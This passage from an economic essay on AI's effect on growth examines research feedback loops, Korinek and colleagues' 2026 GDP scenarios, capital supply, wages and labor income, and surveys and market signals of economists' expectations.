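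Even the low figure for software, 0.44, is fairly close to the threshold. At that figure, AI would have to do a little over 9 percent of chip research instead of 5 percent. If the chip multiplier were about 1.8, as GATE's defaults imply, AI would have to do about a quarter. Both seem achievable if AI has already automated all software research.

The example leaves out bottlenecks because it sets σ at 1. Davidson and colleagues say bottlenecks don't overturn their result if AI takes over tasks fast enough. At σ = 0.5, if machines took over half of the remaining human research tasks every year, the same researchers could quadruple their output every year. That growth would be extraordinarily fast but steady. For growth to keep accelerating, machines would have to take over a rising fraction of the remaining tasks each year, or take over all of them. The result therefore depends on how quickly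 the hardest parts of research, including physical experiments, can be automated.

Aghion and colleagues also consider an economy with mental and physical tasks, in which AI improves itself without limit at the mental ones. If physical tasks are essential, the direct effect on output may be modest. Output explodes only if the AI finds ways to keep improving physical work too, and natural laws may prevent that.

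### Why the scenario model finds so little

Anton Korinek co-wrote both the Davidson paper and the September 2026 scenario model, yet the model gives research almost no role. In its extreme scenario, AI raises GDP by 32 percent by the start of 2030, but the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent higher than it would have been without AI. That stock is then growing by 2.02 percent a year instead of 1.67 percent.

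Korinek and colleagues assume that the share of GDP spent on research is the same with or without AI. In their model, AI therefore increases research only by raising GDP, so a 32 percent rise in GDP raises research by 32 percent. They are in effect treating research as an average industry, with plenty of physical work that AI can't do. If AI made software researchers ten times as productive but did little for other work, the amount of research in the model would barely change.

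With the multiplier of 0.35, 32 percent more research then produces about 10 percent more ideas, but only after decades. The table uses the model's equation to separate these causes. Every row after the first is illustrative.

| Increase in research | Multiplier | Extra ideas by 2030 | Extra ideas in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32%, arriving gradually | 0.35 | 0.6% | 10% |
| 32%, all from mid-2026 | 0.35 | 1.7% | 10% |
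| 32%, all from mid-2026 | 1 | 1.8% | 32% |
| Tenfold, all from mid-2026 | 0.35 | 36% | 124% |

Over three and a half years, the growth of ideas depends most on the amount of research, less on the timing, and hardly at all on the multiplier. The stock of ideas could therefore grow a great deal by 2030 even if ideas are as hard to find as Bloom and colleagues estimate, but only if AI multiplied research across the whole economy almost at once.

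The scenario model also has no feedback from research to AI, because each scenario fixes in advance how capable AI becomes. Korinek and colleagues say the capabilities they assume already include any gains from AI improving itself. A user who expects such gains has to choose a faster scenario and can't use the model to test whether the gains would occur. For these reasons, Korinek and colleagues call their innovation effects "likely a lower bound". The 0.6 percent is a reasonable estimate of what a richer economy's larger research budget would achieve by 2030, but it isn't evidence against the feedback loops that Davidson and colleagues study.

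### Steady growth with automated science

Restrepo lets AI do all of science as well as all production and still finds no singularity. If compute grows at the rate g_Q, output in the long run grows at

g_Y = g_Q × [1 + 1/(1−φ)]

More compute raises production directly and also produces ideas that make every unit of compute more useful. With 1−φ at 3.1 and compute growing by 20 percent a year, output grows by about 26 percent a year, even if the human population shrinks. Using all the compute for production would give annual growth of 20 percent, and using all of it for science would give only about 6 percent.

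Restrepo also works out how a society should divide its compute. If households have the preferences that Korinek and Suh assumed and compute grows at the same 20 percent rate, about 11 percent of compute should go to science in the long run. The share should be higher at first if science has to catch up.

Growth stays steady in this model because compute grows at a fixed rate, whatever scientists discover and however rich people become. If people instead spent a constant share of output on new chips, the same equations would produce a Type II explosion, because doubling compute would more than double output, which would pay for even faster growth in compute. Restrepo notes that an explosion would require an exploding amount of compute. He disagrees with Davidson and colleagues about whether growth and discovery can speed up the supply of compute, and he assumes in his model that they can't.

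### Whether compute limits AI research

The software loop looks like the fastest, because a company can install a better algorithm in days, while a chip factory takes about two years to build. But software research also requires experiments, which use compute, so a company that automated all its researchers' work might still have to wait for chips.

Suppose a company spends half its research budget on compute and half on researchers, and AI then supplies unlimited free researchers while compute stays the same. The largest possible increase in research depends on how easily researchers can substitute for compute.

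| σ between researchers and compute | Largest increase in research |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 5 times |
| 0.9 | About 500 times |
| 1 | No limit |

If σ were 0.5, automated researchers would be useful but hardly revolutionary, while at 0.9 they could transform the field before compute limited them. A small error in σ therefore matters far more here than in most forecasts for the whole economy.

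Better algorithms can also raise the limit that chips place on research. If an algorithm halves the compute an experiment needs, the company can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. Software progress then feeds on itself even at a low σ, as long as the software multiplier is above 1. This fails if experiments are informative only when they use as many operations as the largest training runs. Better algorithms would then improve models without allowing more experiments, so research couldn't speed up for long without more chips.

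Some researchers expect a large acceleration even without more chips. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) estimates a 60 percent chance that, once AI can do all AI research, software improvements would fit more than three years of AI progress, at the current pace, into one year. The result depends on how much automation speeds up research at first, how quickly further software improvements get harder to find, and how far software is from its physical limits. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between researchers and compute is low, the initial speedup will be small.

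METR's and Naam's findings about research work suggest that AI is also some way from doing all the thinking. Choosing good experiments may be one of the last research tasks to be automated, and while people still do it, it limits how much automating the other tasks can achieve.

The doubling time of METR's time horizons has roughly halved since March 2025. A feedback loop would produce that pattern, but so could the rapid growth in compute over the same period, and METR had also changed its tasks. Faster progress at a company whose compute stayed constant would be much better evidence that the software loop works on its own.

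## One model run on modest and on extreme assumptions

Economists who disagree about AI usually differ in both their equations and their inputs, so it is hard to tell which causes the disagreement. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek and colleagues kept one set of equations and changed the inputs. With modest inputs, AI makes American GDP 1.6 percent higher by the start of 2030 than it would otherwise have been, compared with 32.4 percent higher with extreme inputs. Faster research accounts for almost none of the difference.

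### The parts of the model

The model divides workers into two groups. The first does cognitive work, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, and makes up 62 percent of employment. The second is everyone else, such as electricians and cleaners, and AI does not directly affect their tasks.

AI spreads through one performance of a task at a time. A law firm might use it to review some contracts while its staff review the rest. Five inputs describe how far this has gone:

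- Affected tasks are the share of the economy's work, weighted by wages, that AI can do or speed up.
- Diffusion is the fraction of that work on which people actually use AI.
- The gain per use is how much AI lowers the cost of the work, as a logarithm. A log gain of 0.80 lowers the cost of a $100 job to $45.
- The automation share is the fraction of AI use in which AI does the work outright instead of helping a worker.
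- The last input is how many new tasks for people appear for each task that AI takes over.

Automated work needs chips, data centers and other capital. Korinek and colleagues assume an elasticity of capital supply of 3, meaning that the capital stock rises by 3 percent for each 1 percent increase in the rent capital earns.

People who lose cognitive jobs also need time to find new ones, especially in an unfamiliar occupation. In the modest scenario, an unemployed accountant's search for work as an electrician is 17 percent as effective as a search for another office job, and in the extreme scenario it is 4 percent as effective.

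### The three scenarios

| Input | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected tasks | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Diffusion | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Log gain per use | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Automation share | 50% to 90% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per automated task | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

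The third row is the product of the first two. The elasticity of substitution across tasks, σ, is 0.5 throughout.

The mid-2026 figure for affected tasks comes from records of how people use Claude at work. The diffusion figure is a judgment based on US Census Bureau surveys, in which 18 percent of firms used AI in late 2025. Korinek and colleagues chose a lower number because those firms use AI for only some of their work. The gains per use start near those found in trials and at leading firms. The values for 2030 are assumptions.

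| Result at the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Capital stock, compared with no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Labor share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
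| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Without AI, GDP would grow by 2 percent a year, the labor share would stay at 60 percent, and unemployment would stay at 3.8 percent.

The extreme scenario requires the share of work done with AI to rise about 2.4-fold every year for three and a half years. In the modest scenario, it rises by 35 percent a year. Even if AI became as capable as in the extreme scenario, TFP would rise by only about 5 percent instead of 13 if diffusion reached just 20 percent.

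Korinek and colleagues chose the scenarios to cover the range of published predictions. Acemoglu's estimate is close to the modest scenario, and forecasts from banks and consulting firms are close to the substantial one. Korinek and colleagues also place the Penn Wharton forecast with the substantial scenario, but the forecast's 1.5 percent gain in output by 2035 is much closer to the modest scenario.

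### From 0.66 percent to 14.4 percent

The productivity gain in this model is approximately the product of four numbers, as in Acemoglu's formula. The table starts with Acemoglu's inputs and replaces them one at a time with those of the extreme scenario.

| Input | Acemoglu | Extreme | Factor | TFP gain after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None changed | – | – | – | 0.66% |
| Share of tasks AI can affect | 20% | 50% | 2.5 | 1.7% |
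| Share of those on which people use it | 23% | 60% | 2.6 | 4.3% |
| Gain per use | 0.27 | 0.80 | 3.0 | 12.8% |
| Labor share | 53.5% | 60% | 1.1 | 14.4% |

Multiplying the modest inputs gives 0.72 percent, almost the same as Acemoglu's figure. Multiplying the extreme inputs gives a result about 22 times as large, although no single input is more than three times as large. The exact solution for the extreme inputs is slightly lower, at 13.4 percent.

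The MIT Stone Center, which added the three scenarios to its online calculator, warns that the inputs are defined slightly differently. Acemoglu's 23 percent measures where AI would be profitable, while diffusion measures where people use it. His labor share is adjusted for the kinds of work exposed to AI, while the 60 percent is an average for the whole economy.

The gains per use are also measured in different units. Acemoglu's 27 percent is a cost saving, which corresponds to a log gain of 0.31. In logs, the gain per use is therefore about 2.5 times his in the extreme scenario, rather than 3.0 times, and slightly smaller than his in the modest one.

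The gap is larger when measured per year, because Acemoglu's gain takes ten years while the scenarios cover six, from 2024 to 2030. The Stone Center converts the published results to 0.07 percentage points a year for Acemoglu and 2.10 for the extreme scenario, about 30 times as much. Even the modest scenario, at 0.12 points a year, is nearly twice Acemoglu's forecast.

Some of this disagreement comes from different readings of the same evidence. Korinek and colleagues describe their figures for the share of tasks affected (20, 30 and 50 percent) as the low end, the middle and near the high end of the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, which Acemoglu also used. The other two large factors depend on what happens after 2026. For the gain per use to reach 0.80, AI has to become much better than it was in the trials. However, an estimate from conversations with Claude is already 1.6, though that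 is probably too high for the average task.

### Why GDP rises more than productivity

In the extreme scenario, TFP rises by 13 percent but GDP rises by 32 percent. Most of the difference is extra capital.

Suppose a company pays people $100 to review contracts, and AI can do the same work using $45 of rented computing capacity. If the reviewers find equally productive work elsewhere, the economy still gets the contract reviews, plus another $100 of output. Of that $100, $45 pays for the additional capital and $55 is a gain in productivity. GDP therefore rises by nearly twice as much as productivity.

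The same accounting roughly works for the whole economy. In logarithms, which allow the contributions to be added, higher TFP contributes about 13 points to GDP, additional capital contributes about 21, and lower employment subtracts about 5. The total of 29 is close to the simulated GDP increase of 28 points.

Augmentation doesn't have this effect, because the worker stays in the task. The following results from the model's equations show how much this matters. They compare two automation shares in the extreme scenario, assuming that people who lose their jobs find new ones immediately.

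| Extreme scenario with immediate re-employment | GDP | Average wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% automation, no new tasks | +43% | +7% | 45% |
| 50% automation, one new task for every two automated | +24% | +18% | 57% |

The productivity gain is about the same in both rows of the table. More automation produces a larger economy because it brings in more capital, but workers earn less. Slow re-employment reduces the GDP gain in the actual extreme scenario from 43 percent to 32 percent.

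### Where the capital would come from

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an online version of the model, puts 2030 GDP at $44.4 trillion in the extreme scenario, compared with about $33.5 trillion without AI. The capital stock in the model is normally about 3.5 times GDP, so a capital stock 56 percent larger than it would be without AI means roughly $65 trillion of extra capital. Nearly all of it would have to appear between mid-2026 and the start of 2030, at almost $19 trillion a year.

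That is about half of everything the United States would produce in those years. It is also close to what the imaginary planner in Epoch AI's GATE model would invest in AI worldwide, a level Epoch AI itself considered unrealistic. Foreign investors could provide some of the money, as Korinek and colleagues allow, but it is hard to believe that foreign investors and American savers together could provide so much so quickly.

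The amount of capital depends on the elasticity of capital supply. Korinek and colleagues set this elasticity at 3, half the long-run estimate of about 6 from earlier research. They acknowledge that 3 is still higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply, but they chose it because most of the new capital would be computing equipment, which companies can build in a year or two and finance from around the world.

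The return on capital also seems too low to attract that much saving. It rises from 6.5 to 8.3 percent a year after depreciation, while the economy grows by 15 percent. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer soon. The households in Korinek and Suh's earlier model would need a return of about 34 percent to choose consumption growth of 15 percent a year. Korinek and colleagues say that a future version will connect the return on capital to growth, and that this could raise the return substantially.

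A 32 percent rise in GDP by 2030 is therefore unlikely even if AI becomes as capable and widespread as the extreme scenario assumes. The 13 percent rise in TFP is more plausible under those assumptions, because it depends much less on how quickly people can build capital. If AI did each task at a much lower cost than the scenario assumes, it would also need less capital to do the same work.

### Who receives the gains

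Workers as a group earn almost the same in the extreme scenario as they would without AI. Their share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent, but the economy is 32 percent larger, and 0.45 × 1.32 is about 0.60. The average wage rises by 9.7 percent, but about 8 percent fewer people have jobs. Nearly all the additional GDP goes to owners of capital, whose income rises by 81 percent.

Income also shifts substantially between workers, which the total doesn't show. Wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5 percent lower than they would have been without AI, and total pay there is 31 percent lower. In other occupations, wages are 34 percent higher. Demand for construction and nursing rises as the economy gets richer, and AI hasn't made either easier to supply. Korinek and colleagues calculate that restoring the lost income of cognitive workers would take a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP, roughly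 the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined.

Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, takes the stable total as support for his view that a falling labor share need not mean falling labor income. That is correct as arithmetic, but the result here depends on the supply of capital. Productivity gains have to go to workers or to the owners of capital, so to a first approximation

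0.6 × rise in wages + 0.4 × rise in the rent on capital = rise in TFP

For a given gain in TFP, each 1 percent rise in the rent on capital therefore lowers wages by two-thirds of a percent. If capital is slow to arrive, its rent rises a lot, and wages can fall even though the economy is more productive.

| Elasticity of capital supply | Average wage, substantial | Average wage, extreme | GDP, extreme | Total labor income, extreme |
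|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.6% | −9.2% | +21% | −17% |
| 3 | +2.1% | +9.7% | +32% | About 0 |
| 6 | +3.7% | +18.3% | +37% | +7% |
| Unlimited | +5.6% | +30.1% | +43% | +17% |

If workers could change jobs immediately, average wages would fall below their no-AI level at elasticities below about 1.7 in the substantial scenario and 2.1 in the extreme one. The chosen value of 3 isn't far above either figure and already implies an implausible amount of investment, so the model is weak evidence that average wages would rise by 2030.

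Workers can do especially badly when AI is widespread but only moderately better than they are. Korinek and colleagues combined the substantial scenario's capability, diffusion and gain per use with 90 percent automation, no new tasks and an elasticity of 1. GDP still rose by 7.2 percent, but total labor income fell by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of GDP. Compensating cognitive workers would have taken 84 percent of the economy's gains. Acemoglu and Restrepo had warned about this case, in which machines are barely cheaper than the workers they replace.

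Tabarrok thinks the model makes adjustment look too hard. As accountants retire, for example, young people can choose nursing instead of accounting, so the accountants don't need to become nurses. He admits that this won't help much by 2030. He also suggests moving taxes from wages to consumption. He calculates that with a labor share of 45 percent, workers would pay 55 cents less in tax for every dollar moved. That assumes workers account for 45 percent of consumption. During an investment boom, the owners of capital would save much of their income, so workers would account for more of the consumption and their taxes would fall by less than 55 cents.

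Tabarrok also used the model's code to extend the scenarios to ten years and found that only the modest one required a net transfer to workers. But if the extreme scenario's curves continue, by 2036 AI does about 99 percent of cognitive work and still no physical work. Korinek and colleagues stopped at 2030 largely because they had left out robots.

### Lower pay or fewer jobs

When AI reduces the demand for cognitive workers, either their wages fall or some of them lose their jobs, depending on how quickly wages adjust. Korinek and colleagues assume that half of the gap between the actual wage and the wage that would keep everybody employed closes each year.

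If cognitive workers' wages adjusted immediately in the extreme scenario, they would end up 42 percent lower than without AI, but only 2.6 percent of these workers would be unemployed. If half the adjustment took about seven years, their wages would be 2.8 percent higher than without AI and their unemployment rate would reach 24 percent. The adjustment speed chosen for the scenario gives an unemployment rate of 17.9 percent. GDP is less sensitive to this speed, with gains between 29 and 37 percent across these cases.

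According to Anthropic, some outside reviewers questioned whether occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all. In the model they must shrink, because σ is 0.5. If AI makes lawyers 10 percent more productive, people buy only about 5 percent more legal work, so fewer lawyers can do it. If cheaper legal advice led people to buy 15 percent more of it, the number of lawyers would rise. The model can't include both kinds of occupation with a single σ.

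### What American adults expect

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. They asked when AI would match a skilled professional at eight tasks, from writing routine business emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. They also asked how much people would use AI, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long workers who lost their jobs to AI would take to find work in a new occupation.

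The median respondent expected AI to be able to do six of the eight tasks by 2030, people to use it for 40 percent of the work it could do, and a suitable task to take about a third less time. The median respondent also expected half of that use to be automation and finding a new job to take about eight months. When Korinek and colleagues put each person's answers into the model, the median result was GDP 8.6 percent higher than without AI, close to the result in the substantial scenario.

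The respondents did not forecast GDP themselves, and only 3,259 of them answered every question needed for the calculation. Answers from the middle half of respondents imply GDP gains of 3 to 19 percent, and about 30 percent of respondents thought AI would save no time even on a task that suits it.

The result also depends on how the survey measures capability. The list of eight tasks implies that AI will be able to do 71 percent of cognitive work, but cognitive workers' median answer about their own jobs was only 27 percent of working hours. With that figure and the other median answers, the first-order TFP gain falls from 4.6 to 1.8 percent, roughly halfway between the modest and substantial scenarios. People usually know more about their own work than about bookkeeping or contract law, so the lower figure is probably a better guide to what they expect.

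### What the model leaves out

The model's most important omission for workers is robots. In the extreme scenario, wages rise for electricians, builders and nurses because AI can't do their physical work. Capable robots would add to output but could take away much of that wage gain. The model also assumes that AI can affect only the 62 percent of work that is cognitive, so growth of 15 percent a year would slow once AI had spread through most of that work, unless something outside the model sustained it.

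Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, points out that the model also leaves out weak demand, the problem in Imas's island example. With unemployment near 12 percent, a slump in spending would be a serious danger, and the extreme scenario's GDP figure doesn't include its effects. However, the model also omits the extra demand from building data centers, which could raise GDP in the short run.

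The model also leaves out financial crises, catastrophic accidents and government policy, including measures to support workers or stimulate spending. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) lists political opposition to data centers and demands to pause AI development as further omissions. The model doesn't follow individual workers either, so someone who moves from accounting to construction immediately earns the average construction wage. Real workers often take a large pay cut when they change occupations.

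Anthropic published the work through its Anthropic Institute. The company has a financial interest in how people see AI's future, and its usage data provide some of the starting values. Acemoglu, Restrepo, Moll, Tonetti and other outside economists commented on a draft. Partly in response, Korinek and colleagues let returns to capital rise and wages differ between the two groups of workers. Anthropic did not ask the reviewers to endorse the conclusions. Some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects that were already visible.

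Korinek and colleagues assign no probabilities to the scenarios. Because they all start from the same level of AI use, the scenarios should become easier to tell apart within a year or two. In the model, AI does 2.2 percent of the economy's work at the start of 2028 in the modest scenario, 3.9 percent in the substantial one and 7.4 percent in the extreme one.

Most of the usual adoption figures can't distinguish between these paths. Nolan reports that 56.1 percent of businesses tracked by the payments company Ramp were paying for AI in August 2026, up only 0.4 percentage points in a month. That figure counts a company with one paid chatbot account the same as one that has automated half its office work. Telling the paths apart requires data on how much work people do with AI, how much they save, and whether a person still does part of the job.

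## How far economists' expectations have moved

The scenarios of Korinek and colleagues show that economists now study economies in which AI does much of the work. The evidence that economists expect such an economy is much weaker, and the scenarios do not add to it.

### From a workshop to an open letter

In 2024, economists held a workshop on powerful AI at Asilomar, a conference center in California. In 2025, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Ajay Agrawal published *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* through the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), whose working papers most American economists read. The three also edited an NBER volume, *The Economics of Transformative AI*.

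*The Economics of Transformative AI (2025)*, an online guide from You On AI, defines transformative AI as AI that can raise TFP growth to three to five times its historical average. American TFP has recently grown by about 1 percent a year, so that would mean 3 to 5 percent. The volume therefore examines what would happen if AI had very large effects. An economist can work on that question while thinking such effects unlikely.

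In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed an open letter. *We Must Act Now* (2026), the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's official announcement, names Brynjolfsson, Agrawal, Korinek and Tom Cunningham as the organizers. The letter, as quoted in Newsday, begins "AI may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years". The signers say this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. They call for research and for institutions that steer AI toward complementing people.

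The letter uses the words "may" and "could" and gives no growth rate or probability, so somebody who sees a 5 percent chance of such a transformation could sign it in good conscience. Acemoglu signed it, although he still expects AI to add very little to productivity within a decade. In October he wrote that AI companies may be creating "distorted intelligence rather than superintelligence", in a discussion collected in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026). Executives from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also signed, but Silicon Canals points out that they signed in their own names, not for their companies.

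The letter still marks a real change. In 2020, Trammell and Korinek found that most of the literature dealt with moderate effects, and 16 laureates probably would not have signed such a statement then. But economists can take a possibility seriously without predicting it. A month before the letter, the Wall Street Journal asked 16 leading economists how AI would affect the number of jobs. Eight expected no net change, five expected losses and three expected gains, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

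### Published forecasts since 2023

Cunningham's collection of forecasts separates AI insiders from economists and institutions. According to Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), almost all the economists expect AI to add less than 3 percentage points to annual growth, while the insiders expect much more, in some cases as much as 30.

The collection also shows whether economists raised their forecasts as AI improved. Besides the forecasts described earlier, Cunningham lists estimates from the consulting firm McKinsey, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and the European Central Bank (ECB). The table leaves out Korinek and Suh's model and GATE, whose results follow from assumed scenarios.

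| Year | Extra growth a year, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 2023 | McKinsey 0.1 to 0.6, Goldman Sachs 1.5, Baily and colleagues 2.8 |
| 2024 | Acemoglu 0.07, OECD 0.25 to 0.6, Aghion and Bunel 0.68 to 1.3, BIS 2.5 |
| 2025 | Penn Wharton 0.15, IMF 0.2, ECB 0.29, OECD 0.4 to 1.3 |

If anything, economists' forecasts of the gains from AI have fallen. The highest estimate from 2025 is lower than the Goldman Sachs estimate from March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. Some of the later forecasts are for Europe, where economists expect smaller gains, so this doesn't prove that anyone became more pessimistic. But the list, which ends in September 2025, shows no sign that economists raised their forecasts.

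The dozen forecasts are also less independent than they look, since they contain perhaps four or five separate judgments about AI. The IMF and ECB economists used Acemoglu's framework. The BIS economists assumed AI's effect on productivity, 1.5 points a year, rather than estimating it. They based that figure partly on the Goldman Sachs and Baily forecasts, then calculated what it would do to output.

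Comparisons across the whole collection also need care. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) describes a 25-fold gap between Acemoglu and Korinek, but it gets that figure by dividing Korinek's 18 percent a year by Acemoglu's total for ten years. Per year, the gap is about 250-fold. The comparison also sets a forecast by Acemoglu against a scenario by Korinek.

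### Growth forecasts if AI progresses rapidly

A survey can avoid this problem by asking everyone the same question. The most detailed one is by Karger and colleagues, who worked with the Forecasting Research Institute between October 2025 and February 2026. They surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organizations, 38 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour.

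Participants forecast average annual GDP growth in the United States for 2025–2029 and 2045–2049. They first forecast growth taking everything into account, and then forecast it assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It outperforms every freelance programmer, paralegal and customer-service agent, and robots can help in any home or factory. AI counts as able to do a task only if it does it as cheaply and reliably as a person. The scenarios describe what AI can do, and participants had to judge how widely people would use it.

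On average, the economists gave the rapid scenario a probability of 14 percent, the moderate one 47 percent and the slow one 39 percent. The table gives each group's median growth forecasts. The last column gives the group's median 10th and 90th percentile forecasts, which show how uncertain a typical participant was.

| Group | All things considered, 2045–2049 | Rapid progress, 2025–2029 | Rapid progress, 2045–2049 | Range for rapid progress, 2045–2049 |
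|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

The forecasts for 2025–2029 are weak evidence of what economists expect from powerful AI, because in the rapid scenario it might arrive only at the end of that period. By the late 2040s, the economy would have had more than 15 years to adjust to machines that surpass people at most tasks. Yet the median economist expects growth of just 3.5 percent a year, below the American average of about 4 percent between 1951 and 1973. Even the AI experts' median is far below the 18 percent in Korinek and Suh's simulations.

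If AI progresses rapidly and surpasses people at most tasks, the economists' median forecast is that TFP will grow 2.5 percent a year in the late 2040s. The definition of transformative AI above requires at least 3 percent, so the typical economist in the survey doesn't expect AI this capable to be transformative in that sense.

Karger and colleagues calculate that the economists' forecasts imply 25 percent higher GDP in 2050 with rapid progress than in their all-things-considered forecast. In the labor-only formula used earlier for bottlenecks, making another 15 percent of tasks free would raise GDP by that much if σ = 0.3, and another 11 percent would be enough if σ = 0.5. Both shares are small for a technology that can do most tasks.

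Economists most often gave slow adoption as their reason for expecting modest growth, but it can't fully explain these numbers. In the rapid-progress scenario, the median economist expects generative AI to assist with 62 percent of working hours by 2050. The economists must also expect AI to save little on each task, expect very strong bottlenecks, or doubt the scenario they were asked to assume. In their written explanations, some participants did depart from the scenario, most often by assuming faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics than it described. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that the survey prominently displayed historical growth data, which may have pulled the answers toward past growth rates.

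The economists expect larger changes in who receives the income. In their median forecast for 2050, the labor share falls from about 55 percent now to 50 percent, or to 45 percent if AI progresses rapidly. Labor force participation, the share of adults who have or want a job, falls from 62 percent to 55 percent with rapid progress. Karger and colleagues attribute about half of that decline to AI.

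### How much the survey can show about the profession

The economists who answered the survey may not represent the profession well. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and about 3 percent completed it. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, and only two came from the group of well-known economists. Weighting the answers by experience and region corrects for some of these differences. However, people with an unusual interest in AI may have been more willing to spend eight hours on the survey, and the weighting doesn't correct for that.

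With that caution, the forecasts suggest a modest shift. The economists' all-things-considered forecast for 2025–2029 was growth of 2.5 percent a year. Eight of nine forecasts from public institutions, banks and others were between 1.9 and 2.1 percent, and the ninth, from the White House budget office, was 2.8 percent. For the late 2040s, the economists again expected 2.5 percent, compared with 1.3 and 1.6 percent in the two available long-range forecasts. If the difference is mostly due to AI, economists who have thought about the subject expect AI to add between half a point and one point to annual growth.

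More confidence in AI progress has not raised these forecasts much. In February 2026, a separate panel gave the rapid scenario higher probabilities than the main survey's participants did, but its economic forecasts were nearly the same.

### Whether economists disagree about AI or about the economy

Cunningham had concluded from the published forecasts that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics", meaning that forecasters would mostly agree about growth if they agreed about what AI would be able to do. Karger and colleagues tested this by dividing up the variation in economists' GDP forecasts for 2025–2029.

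About 84 percent of the variation in growth forecasts came from uncertainty within each economist's own forecast. Another 16 percent came from economists who assumed the same AI progress but expected different growth. Only 0.3 percent came from disagreement about how likely rapid progress was.

The last figure is so low because the economists' disagreement about the chance of rapid progress has little effect on expected growth. The middle half of them put that chance between 6.7 and 20 percent. In their median forecasts, rapid progress adds about one percentage point to growth compared with the other scenarios, so a 13-point difference in probability changes expected growth by only about 0.13 points. But when they all assumed rapid progress, the middle half of their growth forecasts ranged from 2.9 to 4.5 percent.

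Karger and colleagues' result thus depends on economists expecting very capable AI to add little to growth. If they all expected it to add 20 points, the same disagreement about how likely such AI is would change expected growth by nearly 3 points, and Cunningham would be right. The calculation also merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts some disagreement about AI as disagreement about the economy, but this matters less. The middle half of economists put the chance of slow progress between 17 and 60 percent, but growth differs by only 0.6 points between the two scenarios, so that spread changes expected growth by only about a quarter of a point.

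The conditional forecasts are better evidence about the gap between economists and AI insiders than the division of variance is. Economists who are told to assume very capable AI still expect 3.5 percent growth, so persuading them that such AI is coming would bring them little closer to forecasts of 20 or 30 percent. Part of the gap may still reflect different assumptions about AI, since insiders who expect explosive growth may be imagining machines much better and cheaper than those in the rapid scenario.

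### Near-term forecasts and AI spending

Other recent surveys used vaguer questions or covered only the next few years. In October 2026, the Financial Times published a survey of 94 economists in Asia, Europe and the United States. Huxiu reports that 54 percent of them expected AI to bring significant gains in growth and productivity to many or nearly all G20 economies within ten years. The survey did not quantify "significant", and an economist could reasonably use the word for half a percentage point a year. In September, 151 members of the National Association for Business Economics answered its *Economic Policy Survey* (2026). They were also optimistic about productivity, but increasingly worried about how companies finance AI infrastructure.

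Wall Street forecasts for 2027 treat AI mainly as a source of spending. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *华尔街集体预警* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that large banks expect US growth of 1.9 to 2.5 percent, down from 2.6 percent in 2026, mostly because the fastest growth in AI investment is over. In a December survey described in Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026), macroeconomists most often expected the next recession to begin in 2029 or later, and named a collapse in AI spending as its most likely cause.

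Some individual economists expect more. Gad Levanon forecasts average growth of 3 to 4 percent a year through 2031 if there is no recession, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026). That is well above the official forecasts but far below explosive growth.

### What interest rates and stock prices reveal

Investors lose money when they are wrong, so market prices might be a better guide to expectations than surveys. People who expect to be much richer soon save only if the return is high, so expected growth should show up in interest rates. In the standard model, the interest rate after inflation is

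r = ρ + η × g

where g is the expected growth of consumption per person, and ρ and η have the same meanings as in Korinek and Suh's model. With their values, expected growth of 15 percent a year would require the 34 percent return mentioned earlier. American mortgage rates are close to 7 percent, and economists expect inflation of about 2.5 percent in late 2027. Lenders are clearly not sure that explosive growth is coming.

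However, interest rates can't rule out a substantial chance of it. Suppose a bond pays $1,000 in 30 years, and its buyers see a 10 percent chance that everybody will be enormously rich by then. Another $1,000 would be worth almost nothing to them in that case and as much as before otherwise, so they would pay about 10 percent less for the bond. That would raise its annual yield by only 0.35 percentage points. Even a 50 percent chance would raise it by only 2.3 points.

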